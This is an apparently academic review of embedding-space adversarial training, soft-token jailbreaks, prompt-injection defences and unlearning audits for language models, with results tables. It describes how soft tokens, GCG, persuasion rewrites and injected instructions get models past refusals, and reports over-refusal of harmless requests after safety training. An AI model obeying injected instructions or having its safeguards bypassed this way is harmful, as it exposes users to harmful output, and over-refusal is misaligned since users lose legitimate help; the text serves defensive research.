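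But the objective also makes a refusal more likely at the altered state, and changing the weights affects other states as well. The optimiser typically aims for an affirmative harmful response. If that response opens with a phrase such as "Sure, here is how", the optimiser can make it more likely partly by making the model more agreeable in general. Training against that could discourage helpful answers too. The defence also doesn't cover the untargeted form, which requires the original response everywhere in the ball.

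Hu and colleagues' argument leads them to set the radius to infinity, so that only the number of optimisation steps limits the attack. An infinite ball around a prompt contains every prompt of the same length, harmless or harmful, so separation fails completely. The method relies instead on the optimiser to find states where refusal is right.

Every prompt of the same length is now inside the ball, but this doesn't make the model safe, because the optimiser doesn't necessarily visit every state in the ball during training. Hu and colleagues tuned these settings on plain continuous training, and the resulting Llama3-8B still gave a harmful answer to 88% of test requests under the strongest attack.

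### Putting the balls in better places

Two simple failures motivated Hu and colleagues. Models that resist elaborate optimised attacks may comply when someone puts a harmful request in the past tense or translates it into a language with little training data. The request is still harmful, but the new prompt lies outside the region that training affected. Hu and colleagues blame the small set of training prompts, which represents too little of natural language. Developers have concentrated instead on finding the worst point near each prompt.

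Distributional adversarial training generates more prompts. It starts from a harmful response and uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text at any position, to write prompts that would lead to it. The method samples 1,000 prompts per harmful behaviour, keeps the 16 that work best, and applies continuous training to those. In theory, the error from training on generated prompts instead of real ones is at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\varepsilon$ is the average total variation distance between the real and generated prompts for a given response. That distance is 0 if the two have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. It compares probability distributions over texts, so the bound doesn't depend on where the prompts' representations lie inside the model.

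The Llama3-8B results show what each part contributes. "Inpainting" is an attack that uses a diffusion model to write the prompt, and "best-of-N" tries many random variations of a request. XSTest is a set of harmless requests designed to detect models that refuse too much.

| Training | Harmful answers: best-of-N | Harmful answers: inpainting | Harmful answers: any of five attacks | XSTest score |
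|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 99% | 98% | 100% | 0.66 |
| Continuous | 0% | 88% | 88% | 0.46 |
| Latent | 0% | 94% | 94% | 0.44 |
| Generated prompts, no perturbation | 88% | 23% | 88% | 0.54 |
| Generated prompts with perturbation | 0% | 32% | 36% | 0.46 |

Perturbations protected against small random variations and the generated prompts protected against new wordings, but neither was enough alone. At equal helpfulness, training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour gave 78% robustness to inpainting, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective.

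The improvement is probably smaller for unfamiliar attacks. Inpainting generates prompts the same way the training method does, and it accounts for nearly all the difference between 88% and 36%. The five attacks also don't include translation or a systematic switch to the past tense, so these results don't show whether the method fixes the failures that motivated it.

*MIXAT* moves the balls by rewriting harmful requests with 40 persuasion strategies. If $R(x)$ is the set of rewrites of a request $x$, the adversary can reach any point in

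$$\{x'+\delta : x'\in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon\}$$

Half of the training batches centre the ball on a rewrite instead of the original request. Zephyr-7B was tested against two kinds of attack that were not part of training, in which another language model keeps revising the prompt. After plain continuous training, these attacks succeeded on 27.5% and 55% of requests. After training with the moved balls, neither succeeded on any of the 40 test requests. A ball around the original request evidently did not protect the model enough against rewrites of it.

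Training on perturbed originals and unperturbed rewrites separately was less effective. At least one attack then succeeded on 9 of the 40 requests (22.5%), compared with 6 (15%) when the perturbations started from rewrites, a difference of only three requests.

### Refusing harmless requests

If harmless requests fall inside the balls, training should make models refuse them. *MIXAT* reports the share of 250 harmless XSTest requests that each model answered and the share of harmful requests on which at least one attack succeeded.

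| Model | Measure | No extra training | Balls around originals | Rewrites without balls | Balls around originals and rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Harmless answered | 98.8% | 50.0% | 94.0% | 74.0% |
| | Attacks succeeded | 100% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 15.0% |
| Llama3-8B | Harmless answered | 98.0% | 48.4% | 84.4% | 40.0% |
| | Attacks succeeded | 90.0% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Harmless answered | 99.2% | 52.4% | 71.6% | 40.4% |
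| | Attacks succeeded | 100% | 92.5% | 85.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Harmless answered | 98.8% | 42.0% | 92.0% | 47.2% |
| | Attacks succeeded | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% |

Continuous training, which uses balls around the original requests, made every model refuse many more harmless requests than training on rewrites did. The two methods were about equally poor at stopping every attack. The length of training doesn't explain the difference in refusals, because Zephyr-7B still answered only 45.6% of the harmless requests after a shorter run of continuous training.

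The balls did add some safety, though the combined attack figure doesn't show it. On Zephyr-7B, jailbreaks written by people succeeded on 57.5% of requests after training on rewrites, but on none after continuous training. So the models that refused more harmless requests also refused more harmful ones. XSTest results also vary between runs. In three runs of the combined method on Zephyr-7B that differed only in random seed, the model answered 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% of the harmless requests.

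A failure of separation would cause refusals like these, but the refusals don't prove that it occurred. The experiments didn't measure whether the refused requests lay within the training radius, and training might instead have made the models more inclined to refuse anything unusual. Hidden-layer training shows a similar trade-off. After one version, Zephyr-7B answered 93.2% of harmless requests, but attacks succeeded on 97.5% of harmful ones. After another, these figures fell to 38.4% and 52.5%.

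### Is equal loss equal meaning?

Developers can also use latent training to make a model answer different wordings of a question equally well. The altered activations must then preserve the question's meaning, because the original answer is right only if the question is still the same. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, state that latent adversarial training is "unable to constrain the perturbation to preserve the semantics" of the question. Their method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, adds such a constraint.

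To measure how distance relates to performance, they first gave Llama-2-13b-chat 100 questions and ten paraphrases of each, and scored the answers with a reward model, which is trained to rate responses. For each question, they took the paraphrase with the worst answer and measured its distance from the original at the last token after layer 20 of 40. The rank correlation between this distance and the loss of quality was 0.36.

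The correlation of 0.36 is modest, accounting for about 13% of the variation in ranks. But it does show that wordings of the same question can lie at different distances from the original, and that more distant wordings tend to get worse answers. A small ball would therefore leave out many of the paraphrases that get the worst answers. Fu and Barez also found that the worst paraphrase was farther from the original than two paraphrases typically were from each other. This comparison is less convincing because GPT-4 wrote all the paraphrases, so they may resemble one another in style.

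The method replaces the fixed radius with a limit on how much the loss may change. Let $J(\delta)$ be the model's loss on a reference answer after the perturbation. The inner loop solves

$$\max_\delta \lVert\delta\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad |J(\delta)-J(0)|\le\tau$$

where $\tau$ is a small tolerance. The outer loop then trains the model to give the reference answer from the perturbed state. Fu and Barez reason that a paraphrase generally doesn't raise the loss by much.

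But two states can have the same loss and different meanings. Suppose the model gives the reference answer a probability of 0.2 both before and after the perturbation, so the loss is 1.61 both times. The remaining 0.8 might belong to other correct answers before the perturbation and to answers to a different question afterwards. The constraint doesn't prevent this, because it depends only on the probability of the reference answer. It can also rule out states with the same meaning. Translating a question into French preserves its meaning but makes an answer in English much less likely.

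The constraint may also rule out the cases that matter most. If a bad paraphrase makes the reference answer much less likely, its state violates the constraint, so the inner loop can't use it. But a perturbation can grow very long without affecting the loss if it follows directions that the later layers are insensitive to. In the experiments, the perturbations grew steadily at all three tolerances, from 0.01 to 0.10, and tightening the tolerance had little effect on their length.

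To test the trained models, Fu and Barez compared their answers with GPT-4's. The worst-case win rate uses only the paraphrase on which each model did worst:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Plain latent training | Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b | 1.44% | 2.04% | 1.99% |
| Mistral-7b-v0.3 | 0.01% | 1.38% | 1.59% |
| Llama-2-13b | 0.04% | 2.50% | 4.01% |

Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing scored about 0.5 to 4 percentage points higher than ordinary fine-tuning. It did slightly worse than plain latent training, which has no constraint on meaning, on one model and better on the other two. On Llama-3-8b, training the model to respond consistently to written paraphrases did better than either, at 3.09%. Fu and Barez also report a score of 4.98% for Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing on that model in an ablation study, so results for the same method can differ by more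 than most of the gaps in the table. The average win rate across paraphrases was 0.3 to 2 points higher with Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing than with plain latent training on all three models.

### A theory in which a larger radius is better

Attackers supply text, so it isn't obvious why training on vectors that match no text should help. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, analyse this in a simplified transformer with linear attention. The prompt contains $N$ solved examples of a linear regression problem, and the model has to solve one more. Training perturbs each example's embedding by up to $\epsilon$. At test time, an attacker changes the last $M$ examples themselves by up to $\rho$ each. Fu and Wang prove that the error under attack is at most

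$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ describe how much the embedding matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. For a given embedding matrix, a larger training radius lowers the bound, so perturbing embeddings can protect against attacks on the input.

The theory assumes separation by defining the correct solution as unchanged, however far training moves the embeddings. No altered prompt in the theory calls for a different response, so nothing in it corresponds to a harmless request that the model should answer. The attacker can also only change existing examples, not make the prompt longer.

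A special case shows how the model becomes robust. Suppose that each input is a single number with variance 1, the prompt has very many examples, and the embedding multiplies inputs by $s$. Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model's prediction then reduces to

$$\text{prediction}=\frac{s^2}{s^2+\epsilon^2}\times\text{correct answer}$$

With $s=1$, a radius of 1 halves the prediction and a radius of 3 reduces it to a tenth. The model becomes less sensitive to changes in its prompt by relying less on the prompt. With $s=3$, a radius of 3 only halves the prediction, since multiplying the embeddings by 3 has the same effect as dividing the radius by 3. The same is true of the bound. The strength of a given radius therefore depends on the scale of the embeddings.

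Real models also became less useful. Fu and Wang applied continuous training with a radius of 0.05 per token to six models. In Mistral-7B, the success rate of GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of tokens, fell from 74.6% to 7.4%, but the model's win rate against an older model on ordinary instructions also fell, from 91.0% to 15.8%. Following the theory, they added a penalty that makes the singular values more equal. This raised Mistral-7B's win rate to 29.1% with almost the same protection against GCG, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's win rate from 45.7% to 29.7%.

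### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email, a web page or other data that an AI agent reads. The agent should carry out the user's request and ignore the hidden instructions. Altering those instructions doesn't change what the agent should do, so a developer has good reason to stipulate separation. If continuous training still works poorly against prompt injection, the cause must be something other than the separation assumption.

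In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) inserted ten soft tokens into each injected instruction and optimised them for five or ten steps to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct obey it. They then trained the model to prefer the answer to the user's request. Across six configurations, the attack success rate was between 2.2% and 7.0%, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed text templates. One configuration also reduced the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 46.7% to 25.9%.

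A weak inner loop might explain this. The optimiser moves each coordinate by roughly 0.0005 per step, so after ten steps a soft token with 4,096 coordinates has moved at most about 0.3 from the common word where it started. Ten steps gave lower attack success than five in every position the researchers tried, and they didn't report longer searches. The experiment also inserted new vectors instead of perturbing the existing prompt within a ball, so it isn't a direct test of the standard method.

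The choice of test attacks matters even more. The comparison used fixed injection templates, which resemble the ones in the text training. When an attacker could try up to 800 injections and learn from the results, the model trained on fixed templates failed in 89.1% of cases, so its 1.8% failure rate in the comparison was a poor measure of its robustness. The comparison also doesn't show how the continuous versions would have done against such an attacker.

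Chen and colleagues then searched for strong attacks in text, trying 240 candidate injections for each training example. With the same training loss as before, this reduced the adaptive attacker's success rate from 89.1% to 29.2%, and a new loss reduced it to 12.3%. Every candidate is a prompt that an attacker could use, so the developer doesn't have to assume that altered vectors stand in for text.

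### What a certified radius guarantees

Training against an optimiser doesn't prove that a model behaves well throughout a ball. A certificate does. For a prompt with token embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_n$, a certificate of radius $r$ states that some property of the output holds for every choice of perturbations with

$$\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le r \quad\text{for all } i=1,\dots,n$$

A Lipschitz bound is one way to get a certificate. If the log-odds of refusing are 8, and no step changes them by more than 4 times its length, the model remains more likely to refuse than not after any step shorter than 2, however long an optimiser searches for an exception.

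But the ball may contain very few real prompts. If no other token's embedding is within $r$ of any token in the prompt, the ball contains only the original text. If each token in a 12-token prompt has two neighbours within that distance, the ball contains $3^{12}$, or 531,441, texts. These differ from the original only by one-for-one token replacements, so they all have 12 tokens and don't include a translation or past-tense version with 13.

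A certificate also covers only the stated property, so a guarantee that the first token will begin a refusal does not cover what the model writes later.

Whether the guaranteed consistency is desirable still depends on how far apart inputs with different meanings are. If the tokens for "withhold" and "administer" are within the radius of each other, a certificate that the answer stays the same throughout the ball proves that the model gives the same answer to opposite instructions.

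## What does it show when altered embeddings elicit refused or forgotten text?

Evaluators who can edit a model's input vectors can often make it write text that it normally refuses to write or that its developers tried to make it forget. The model may still store the text but not produce it on ordinary prompts, or the optimised vectors may have supplied the text.

### Searching over vectors instead of words

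A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ prompts of 20 tokens, which is too many to try, and a token can't be changed slightly to see whether the prompt gets slightly better. But someone who feeds vectors straight into the model can move them by tiny amounts in any direction, and the gradient gives the direction that makes a chosen output more likely. Repeating such steps is usually much faster than searching over words. Researchers call the optimised vectors soft tokens because they take the place of tokens but need not match any word.

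People who use a model through a chat window or other text interface can't alter the embeddings, because the service looks up the vectors for them. The developer can, and so can anyone who downloads an open model's weights or steals a closed model's. According to *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing safeguards against people who modify models, the best open-weight models are only several months behind the closed ones. Embedding-space attacks are therefore a realistic threat to fairly capable models.

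### Early results on refusal and unlearning

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) attacked four open models that normally refuse harmful requests. They left each request unchanged, appended soft tokens, and optimised these tokens until the reply began with a phrase such as "Sure, here is a guide". They did not limit how far the soft tokens could move.

When the researchers optimised soft tokens for each request separately, at least one attempt avoided a refusal for 99.4% to 100% of requests. They also optimised one set of soft tokens on a quarter of the requests and tested it on the rest. On Llama 2, this set succeeded 93.6% of the time, compared with 88.8% for a version of the model they had fine-tuned to stop refusing.

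Any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, so a useless answer could count too. A separate classifier rated the replies produced under attack as more toxic for three of the four models, but nobody checked whether the instructions in them would work.

If a reply contains harmful information that the attacker didn't supply, then someone with the weights can get that information from the model. An evaluator of refusals therefore needs to know that the information came from the model, but doesn't need the altered input to mean the same as the original request.

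Unlearning raises the same question about where the information came from. Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, using 55 questions with short answers:

| Model and method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, one attempt | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, 100 sampled answers, no soft tokens | 27.8% |
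| Unlearned model, best soft-token attack | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, soft tokens and sampling together | 38.2% |

The attacks had many attempts at each question, and one correct answer was enough to count as a success. The original model, which had forgotten nothing, had only one attempt, so the combined attack could score higher. Sampling repeatedly from the ordinary prompt answered only about two fewer questions than the best soft-token attack. The unlearned model probably still held many of the facts, but the soft tokens added little to the evidence for that.

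Schwinn and colleagues also used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 fictitious authors. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on the answers, applied unlearning, and attacked the resulting model. The attack raised ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, from 0.26–0.28 to 0.49–0.54. But word overlap can rise without the model recovering any facts. If the correct answer is "Her father was a florist", then "Her father was a dentist" matches four of the five words. To interpret a score of 0.5, we need to know what the same attack scores on a model that was never trained on text about these authors.

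As a safeguard, the optimisation targeted only an opening such as "Sure, the answer is" and never used the answers themselves. Soft tokens optimised on some questions also worked on others, with a best result of 28.6% on unseen Harry Potter questions.

### The same nearest word, a different effect

An evaluator might try to interpret an altered vector by finding the vocabulary token closest to it. If that is still the original token, the prompt might seem unchanged.

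Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give evidence against this in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on six tasks in sequence, from detecting anger in tweets to writing headlines. They then perturbed the embeddings of each text, limiting the total Euclidean length of the change to 0.1. On all six tasks, the nearest token by cosine similarity stayed the same at every position. Yet in a robustness test with perturbed input embeddings, the model's average score fell from 53.2 to 32.3.

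The token check used a one-step search for the worst perturbation, and the robustness test may have used a longer one, so the two results might not apply to exactly the same vectors. Still, Liu and colleagues found a comfortable margin in the token check, where the cosine with the original token at every position was typically at least 0.07 higher than with any other token.

The word nearest to an altered embedding is a poor guide to the model's behaviour because the model doesn't compute which word is nearest. Suppose embeddings were single numbers, with "withhold" at 0 and "administer" at 10, and the later layers switched from one recommendation to the other at 3. A vector at 4 is closest to "withhold", but the model treats it like "administer". The model also treats vectors at 4 and 6 alike, although their nearest words differ. The vocabulary's vectors determine where the nearest word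 changes and the later layers determine where the behaviour changes, so the two boundaries need not coincide.

Moving a vector onto its nearest token usually changes its effect. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, found that their optimised vectors stopped working when moved this way, even when they added noise during optimisation or used other measures of distance. An attack that works with vectors therefore doesn't show that a similar text prompt would work.

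### Auditing a model that never knew the answer

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison with an untrained model in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They tested an audit based on the reasonable assumption that successful unlearning should make the forgotten text harder to elicit from the model than it was before.

They fine-tuned Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) on TOFU, then applied seven unlearning methods. Gradient ascent makes the forgotten answers less likely, and gradient difference also preserves the answers the model should keep. A third method trains the model to say it doesn't know, and a fourth uses distillation. Negative preference optimisation treats the forgotten answers as bad examples, and the last two methods combine it with gradient difference or distillation.

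For each question, the auditor appended soft tokens and optimised them to make the model produce the exact answer. If the search failed within 3,000 steps, the auditor doubled the number of soft tokens, up to 16. The result is the average number of soft tokens needed over five runs per question. The crucial control was the original model, before training on the fictitious authors.

| Model | Soft tokens needed, Llama 2 | Soft tokens needed, Llama 3 |
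|---|---|---|
| Never fine-tuned on the authors | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Fine-tuned on the authors | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Fine-tuned, then unlearned by one of seven methods | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

The audit elicited the answers about as easily from a model that had never been trained on them as from one that had. Llama 2 is the better control because it came out before TOFU, while Llama 3 came out afterwards and might have been trained on it.

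None of the differences between models was statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.509). The standard deviations were above 3, so the test could have missed a small difference, but an auditor couldn't use such a small and noisy difference to judge whether a model had forgotten a particular fact. When Chen and colleagues allowed 10,000 steps, one or two soft tokens were enough to elicit every answer.

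They also trained a classifier to distinguish soft tokens optimised on the original model from those optimised on the fine-tuned one. It learned to do this, but it didn't generalise to the unlearned models.

### Why the audit is uninformative

A test provides evidence for stored knowledge only if it succeeds more often on models that have the knowledge than on models that don't. In terms of odds,

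$$\frac{P(\text{stored}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{not stored}\mid\text{success})}=\frac{P(\text{stored})}{P(\text{not stored})}\times\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{stored})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{not stored})}$$

If the attack always succeeds, the last fraction is 1. An auditor who thought there was a 50% chance that the model had kept a fact should still think so after it succeeds. But if another test succeeds on 60% of models that hold the fact and 5% of those that don't, a success would raise the probability from 50% to 92%.

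Chen and colleagues' attack always succeeds because the auditor has to provide the correct answer. The optimiser compares the model's output with that answer at every step and adjusts the soft tokens to reduce the difference. Information about the answer therefore enters the soft tokens and, through them, the output.

Random strings show how much information soft tokens can carry. Chen and colleagues chose printable characters at random, so the strings were almost certainly absent from the training data and no character helped to predict the next. They used only soft tokens, with no question. One soft token elicited strings of 150 characters, and ten elicited strings of over 400. Some searches failed and had to be restarted, at most ten times per string.

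A rough count of bits makes this less surprising. A random character from the 94 printable ones carries $\log_2 94 \approx 6.55$ bits, so 150 of them carry about 983. An ordinary token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, so a text prompt would need at least 66 tokens to specify an arbitrary string of that length. A soft token in these models has 4,096 coordinates, which at 16 bits each store 65,536 bits. The model would need to use only about 1.5% of those bits to produce the string.

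These results don't fully refute the earlier unlearning attacks. Schwinn and colleagues optimised their soft tokens to produce an affirmative opening and left the answer out of the target, so the optimisation had no direct way to encode the answer in the tokens. The answers could therefore have come from the model's weights, though the results still need a control and a better measure of correctness.

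### A theorem about reachable outputs

A function is surjective if every possible output has some input that produces it. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that the layers of most modern transformers have this property when their inputs can be any vectors. Each of a layer's two additions has the following form, where $f$ is attention or the feedforward network:

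$$g(x)=x+f(\text{LayerNorm}(x))$$

Normalisation bounds the vector that $f$ receives, so $f$ can add only a limited amount, however large the input $x$ is.

The argument is easiest to see with single numbers. Suppose $f$ adds between −1 and 1 to the input, and we want an output of 5. An input of 4 gives at most 5, and an input of 6 gives at least 5. Because the output changes continuously with the input, some input from 4 to 6 gives exactly 5.

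For vectors, we need to find an $x$ that satisfies $x = y - f(\text{LayerNorm}(x))$, where $y$ is the target. The right-hand side is continuous and maps a large enough ball into itself, so Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one point unchanged. That point is the required input. A stack of surjective layers is also surjective, so the result extends to the whole transformer up to its final vectors.

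The proof doesn't depend on training. Even in a transformer with random weights, any sequence of final vectors can be produced by some sequence of input vectors. The existence of such an input therefore can't show what a model has learned.

Jiang and Haghtalab also ran the search on GPT-2. They chose 20 sentences from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, years after GPT-2's training, and 25 sequences of random words. They found input vectors that made the model produce all 45.

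The theorem applies to continuous vectors, so it doesn't show that a text prompt exists for every output. It also doesn't show that a search will find the right vectors. And it uses one input vector for each output position, whereas a chatbot generates a long reply from a prompt by feeding its own output back in. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that surjectivity fails in a version of this process in which the model's first output vector becomes its next input. The layers can move a vector only a limited distance, so the second output vector has to stay near the first. Neither proof covers real chatbots, which feed back the embedding of the chosen token instead. The evidence that one soft token can elicit a long string is therefore experimental.

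### Limiting what the attack can supply

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose that evaluations should add as little information to the model as possible, and argue that even text prompts can add too much. In earlier work, a 100-token text prefix raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology with almost 1,300 questions. Each answer is one of four letters, or 2 bits, so specifying 55% of the answers takes about 1,430 bits. The prefix can hold about 1,500 bits, which is enough to encode them.

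This calculation shows that the prefix had room for the answers, but not that it contained them. The optimiser used fewer than ten questions, so it had no direct way to learn the answers to the rest.

Feng and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on the test's answers until it had memorised them, then optimised a prefix on that model using seven questions. When they gave the prefix to the original model, which hadn't been trained on the answers, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a prefix can add knowledge. The prefix might also have helped the model use biology it already knew, but either way, a rise in accuracy doesn't prove that unlearning failed.

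Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse. The same kind of attack nearly restored accuracy when the model only had to pick a letter, but helped little when it had to write out the answer. Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictitious authors. It then did better on questions about other authors, whom it had never read about, so the questions must contain patterns that reveal some of the answers.

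One way to limit capacity is to measure the shortest text prompt that produces a passage. The adversarial compression ratio is

$$\text{ACR}=\frac{\text{tokens in the passage}}{\text{tokens in the shortest prompt that elicits it}}$$

A ratio of 10 means, for example, that a 5-token prompt elicits a 50-token passage. Such a prompt is too short to spell out the passage, so most of the text must come from the model. But any good model could predict some passages, such as a list of the months, so an evaluator needs to compare the ratio with that of similar passages the model never read. Earlier researchers found that the ratio for Harry Potter text didn't change after unlearning. Counting soft tokens the same way would be misleading, because each one can hold much more information than a word.

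Ordinary prompts are an even simpler test. Chen and colleagues found that the Harry Potter model revealed all the supposedly forgotten information when they paraphrased the questions by hand and used a chat format. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that simple prompting strategies raised accuracy on unlearning benchmarks by up to 1,750%. An increase that large is possible only if accuracy started below about 5.4%, so it mostly reflects the low starting score rather than how much the model recovered. But a prompt in plain words is much less likely than a soft token to contain the answer itself, and people can read it to check.

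### The case for stress tests

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, defend tests that go beyond what a typical user could do. They want a safety margin for AI models like the one engineers use when they design buildings for several times the expected load. A search over text prompts can find only some of the prompts that work, so it may miss a model's worst behaviour. Tampering with activations or weights might expose weaknesses that a future text attack could exploit.

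One study applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to remove knowledge of hazardous biology. It saved several versions of the model from each method and attacked these with five kinds of text attack and six kinds of tampering. It optimised each attack to work on any question, so that the attack would not simply force an answer.

The original model answered 70% of the test questions correctly, and guessing would give 25%. The best version from each unlearning method scored between 24% and 32%. The strongest text attack raised scores to between 27% and 39%, and the strongest tampering attack raised them to between 36% and 71%. The model that scored 36% resisted tampering best, but it often struggled to write fluently. Fine-tuning could undo the best unlearning methods within 16 steps.

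Success with embedding-space attacks correlated with success with text attacks, which supports using embedding-space attacks as a warning sign. But Che and colleagues base their claim of a conservative estimate of text attacks' success on fine-tuning, because it usually did better than the best text attack. A model that resists a few steps of fine-tuning will probably resist text attacks too, but resisting a particular embedding-space attack doesn't support the same conclusion.

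The comparison with buildings is also limited because a stress test is useful only if some designs can pass it, and no model could pass Chen and colleagues' audit, even one that had never learned the answers. Optimising one attack for all questions avoids much of this problem, because the optimiser doesn't use the answers that will be used to test the model. But the attack could still exploit patterns in the questions, as Phi-1.5 did, so a control is still necessary.

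The ideal control is a model trained from the start without the forgotten data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that such retraining is too expensive for modern language models. Testing with invented facts avoids the retraining, because any model released before someone invented them can serve as the control. This works for fictitious authors, but not for real biology, which is in every large model's training data.

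### What a success or a failure supports

The value of a result depends on what the optimiser saw and what kind of input it could change:

| Test | If the model gives the answer | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Soft tokens optimised for the exact answer | No evidence that the model stored it | The search was probably too short |
| Soft tokens optimised without the answer | Evidence of storage, if a never-trained control does clearly worse | Weak evidence of removal, since another search might succeed |
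| Short text prompts written without the answer | Evidence of storage, with the same control, and of a risk from ordinary users | Weak evidence of removal |
| A few steps of fine-tuning on other material | Evidence that someone with the weights can recover it, with the same control | Good evidence that text attacks will fail too, but not proof of removal |

For refusals, a successful embedding-space attack shows that people with the weights can get around the model's safety training. This is serious for an open model, but for a closed one it matters mainly if the weights leak or a text prompt can have the same effect. A failed attack is less informative, because a model trained to resist such attacks may still comply with a reworded request.

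## Does a changed representation show that knowledge has been removed?

Elicitation tests depend on someone finding the right input. An evaluator can instead compare a model's activations before and after unlearning on the forget data, which are the texts the model should no longer know. A large change in activations shows that the knowledge is gone only if coverage holds, which requires states with the same meaning to lie close together. Here "same meaning" is closest to same behaviour, but it must also include behaviour that a little more training would bring back.

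### Training a model to move its activations

Two methods from 2024 train directly for distance. Li and colleagues introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) together with WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. RMU pushes activations on the forget data towards a random vector. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), the developer draws a random unit vector $u$, multiplies it by a constant $c$, and uses the result as the target for every forget token. Another term keeps activations on the retain data, the texts the model should still handle well, close to those of a frozen copy of the original model:

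$$\mathcal L_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb E_{x\in D_{\text{forget}}}\lVert h_\theta(x)-c\,u\rVert^2+\beta\,\mathbb E_{x\in D_{\text{retain}}}\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{ref}}(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the activation at one chosen layer, $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy's activation at that layer, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the terms. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) treats the layer and $c$ as settings to tune, so the resulting distance depends partly on the developer's choice of $c$. A larger $c$ doesn't necessarily remove more knowledge.

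*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) points out that RMU collapses the representations of the forget data to a single point. A model that had never read those texts would still represent "enzyme" and "temperature" differently. A complete collapse would prevent the later layers from distinguishing hazardous questions, so the model couldn't answer them. But both terms of the loss depend only on activations at the chosen layer, so they give no gradient to the weights in later layers. Any knowledge in those weights stays there, and further training could make it usable again.

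*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) aims to interrupt harmful output, not to delete knowledge. Its training pushes activations on harmful text to right angles with the original ones. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) writes the loss as

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CB}}=\alpha\,\lVert h_{\text{safe}}-h'_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2+\beta\,\max\big(0,\cos(h_{\text{harm}},h'_{\text{harm}})\big)$$

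where $h$ is the original activation and $h'$ the new one. The harmful term reaches zero once the two are at right angles.

A model could satisfy that term without losing any information. Suppose training paired up the coordinates of every harmful activation and rotated each pair by 90°, so that (3, 4) became (−4, 3). Every activation would then be at right angles to its original, but the distances and angles among the harmful texts would be unchanged, and rotating the pairs back would restore the original activations. Real training is unlikely to find exactly this solution, but the loss doesn't rule it out.

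The circuit-breaker researchers plotted the cosines for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a harmful response and concluded that the training had changed the representations as intended. They also suggested using a probe to detect the change and stop the model from writing further. This requires only that harmful text reliably trigger the change, so it could work even if the model still has the knowledge.

Later re-evaluations tested both methods with stronger attacks. Models with circuit breakers still gave harmful answers when attacked with optimised embeddings or long conversations, and brief fine-tuning recovered much of the knowledge RMU had seemed to remove.

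### What CKA and PCA measures detect

Comparing a text's vectors in two models can mislead, because the models may use different coordinates for the same information. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) argues that representations that differ only by a rotation should count as identical, since they are equally useful for any later task. That is reasonable for comparing stored information but not behaviour, because if training rotated one layer's output, the next layer's weights would no longer match it and the model's answers would change.

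Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids the problem by comparing relations among texts. Let $X$ hold one model's activations, with one row per text, and let $Y$ hold the other model's activations for the same texts. After subtracting the average row from each, we compute the dot product of every pair of rows. This gives two tables, $K_X=XX^\top$ and $K_Y=YY^\top$, and CKA is the cosine similarity between them:

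$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(K_XK_Y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K_X^2)}\,\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K_Y^2)}}$$

The CKA score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating all the vectors leaves their dot products unchanged. Doubling their lengths multiplies every dot product by four, but this factor cancels in the fraction. Neither change therefore affects the score, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes.

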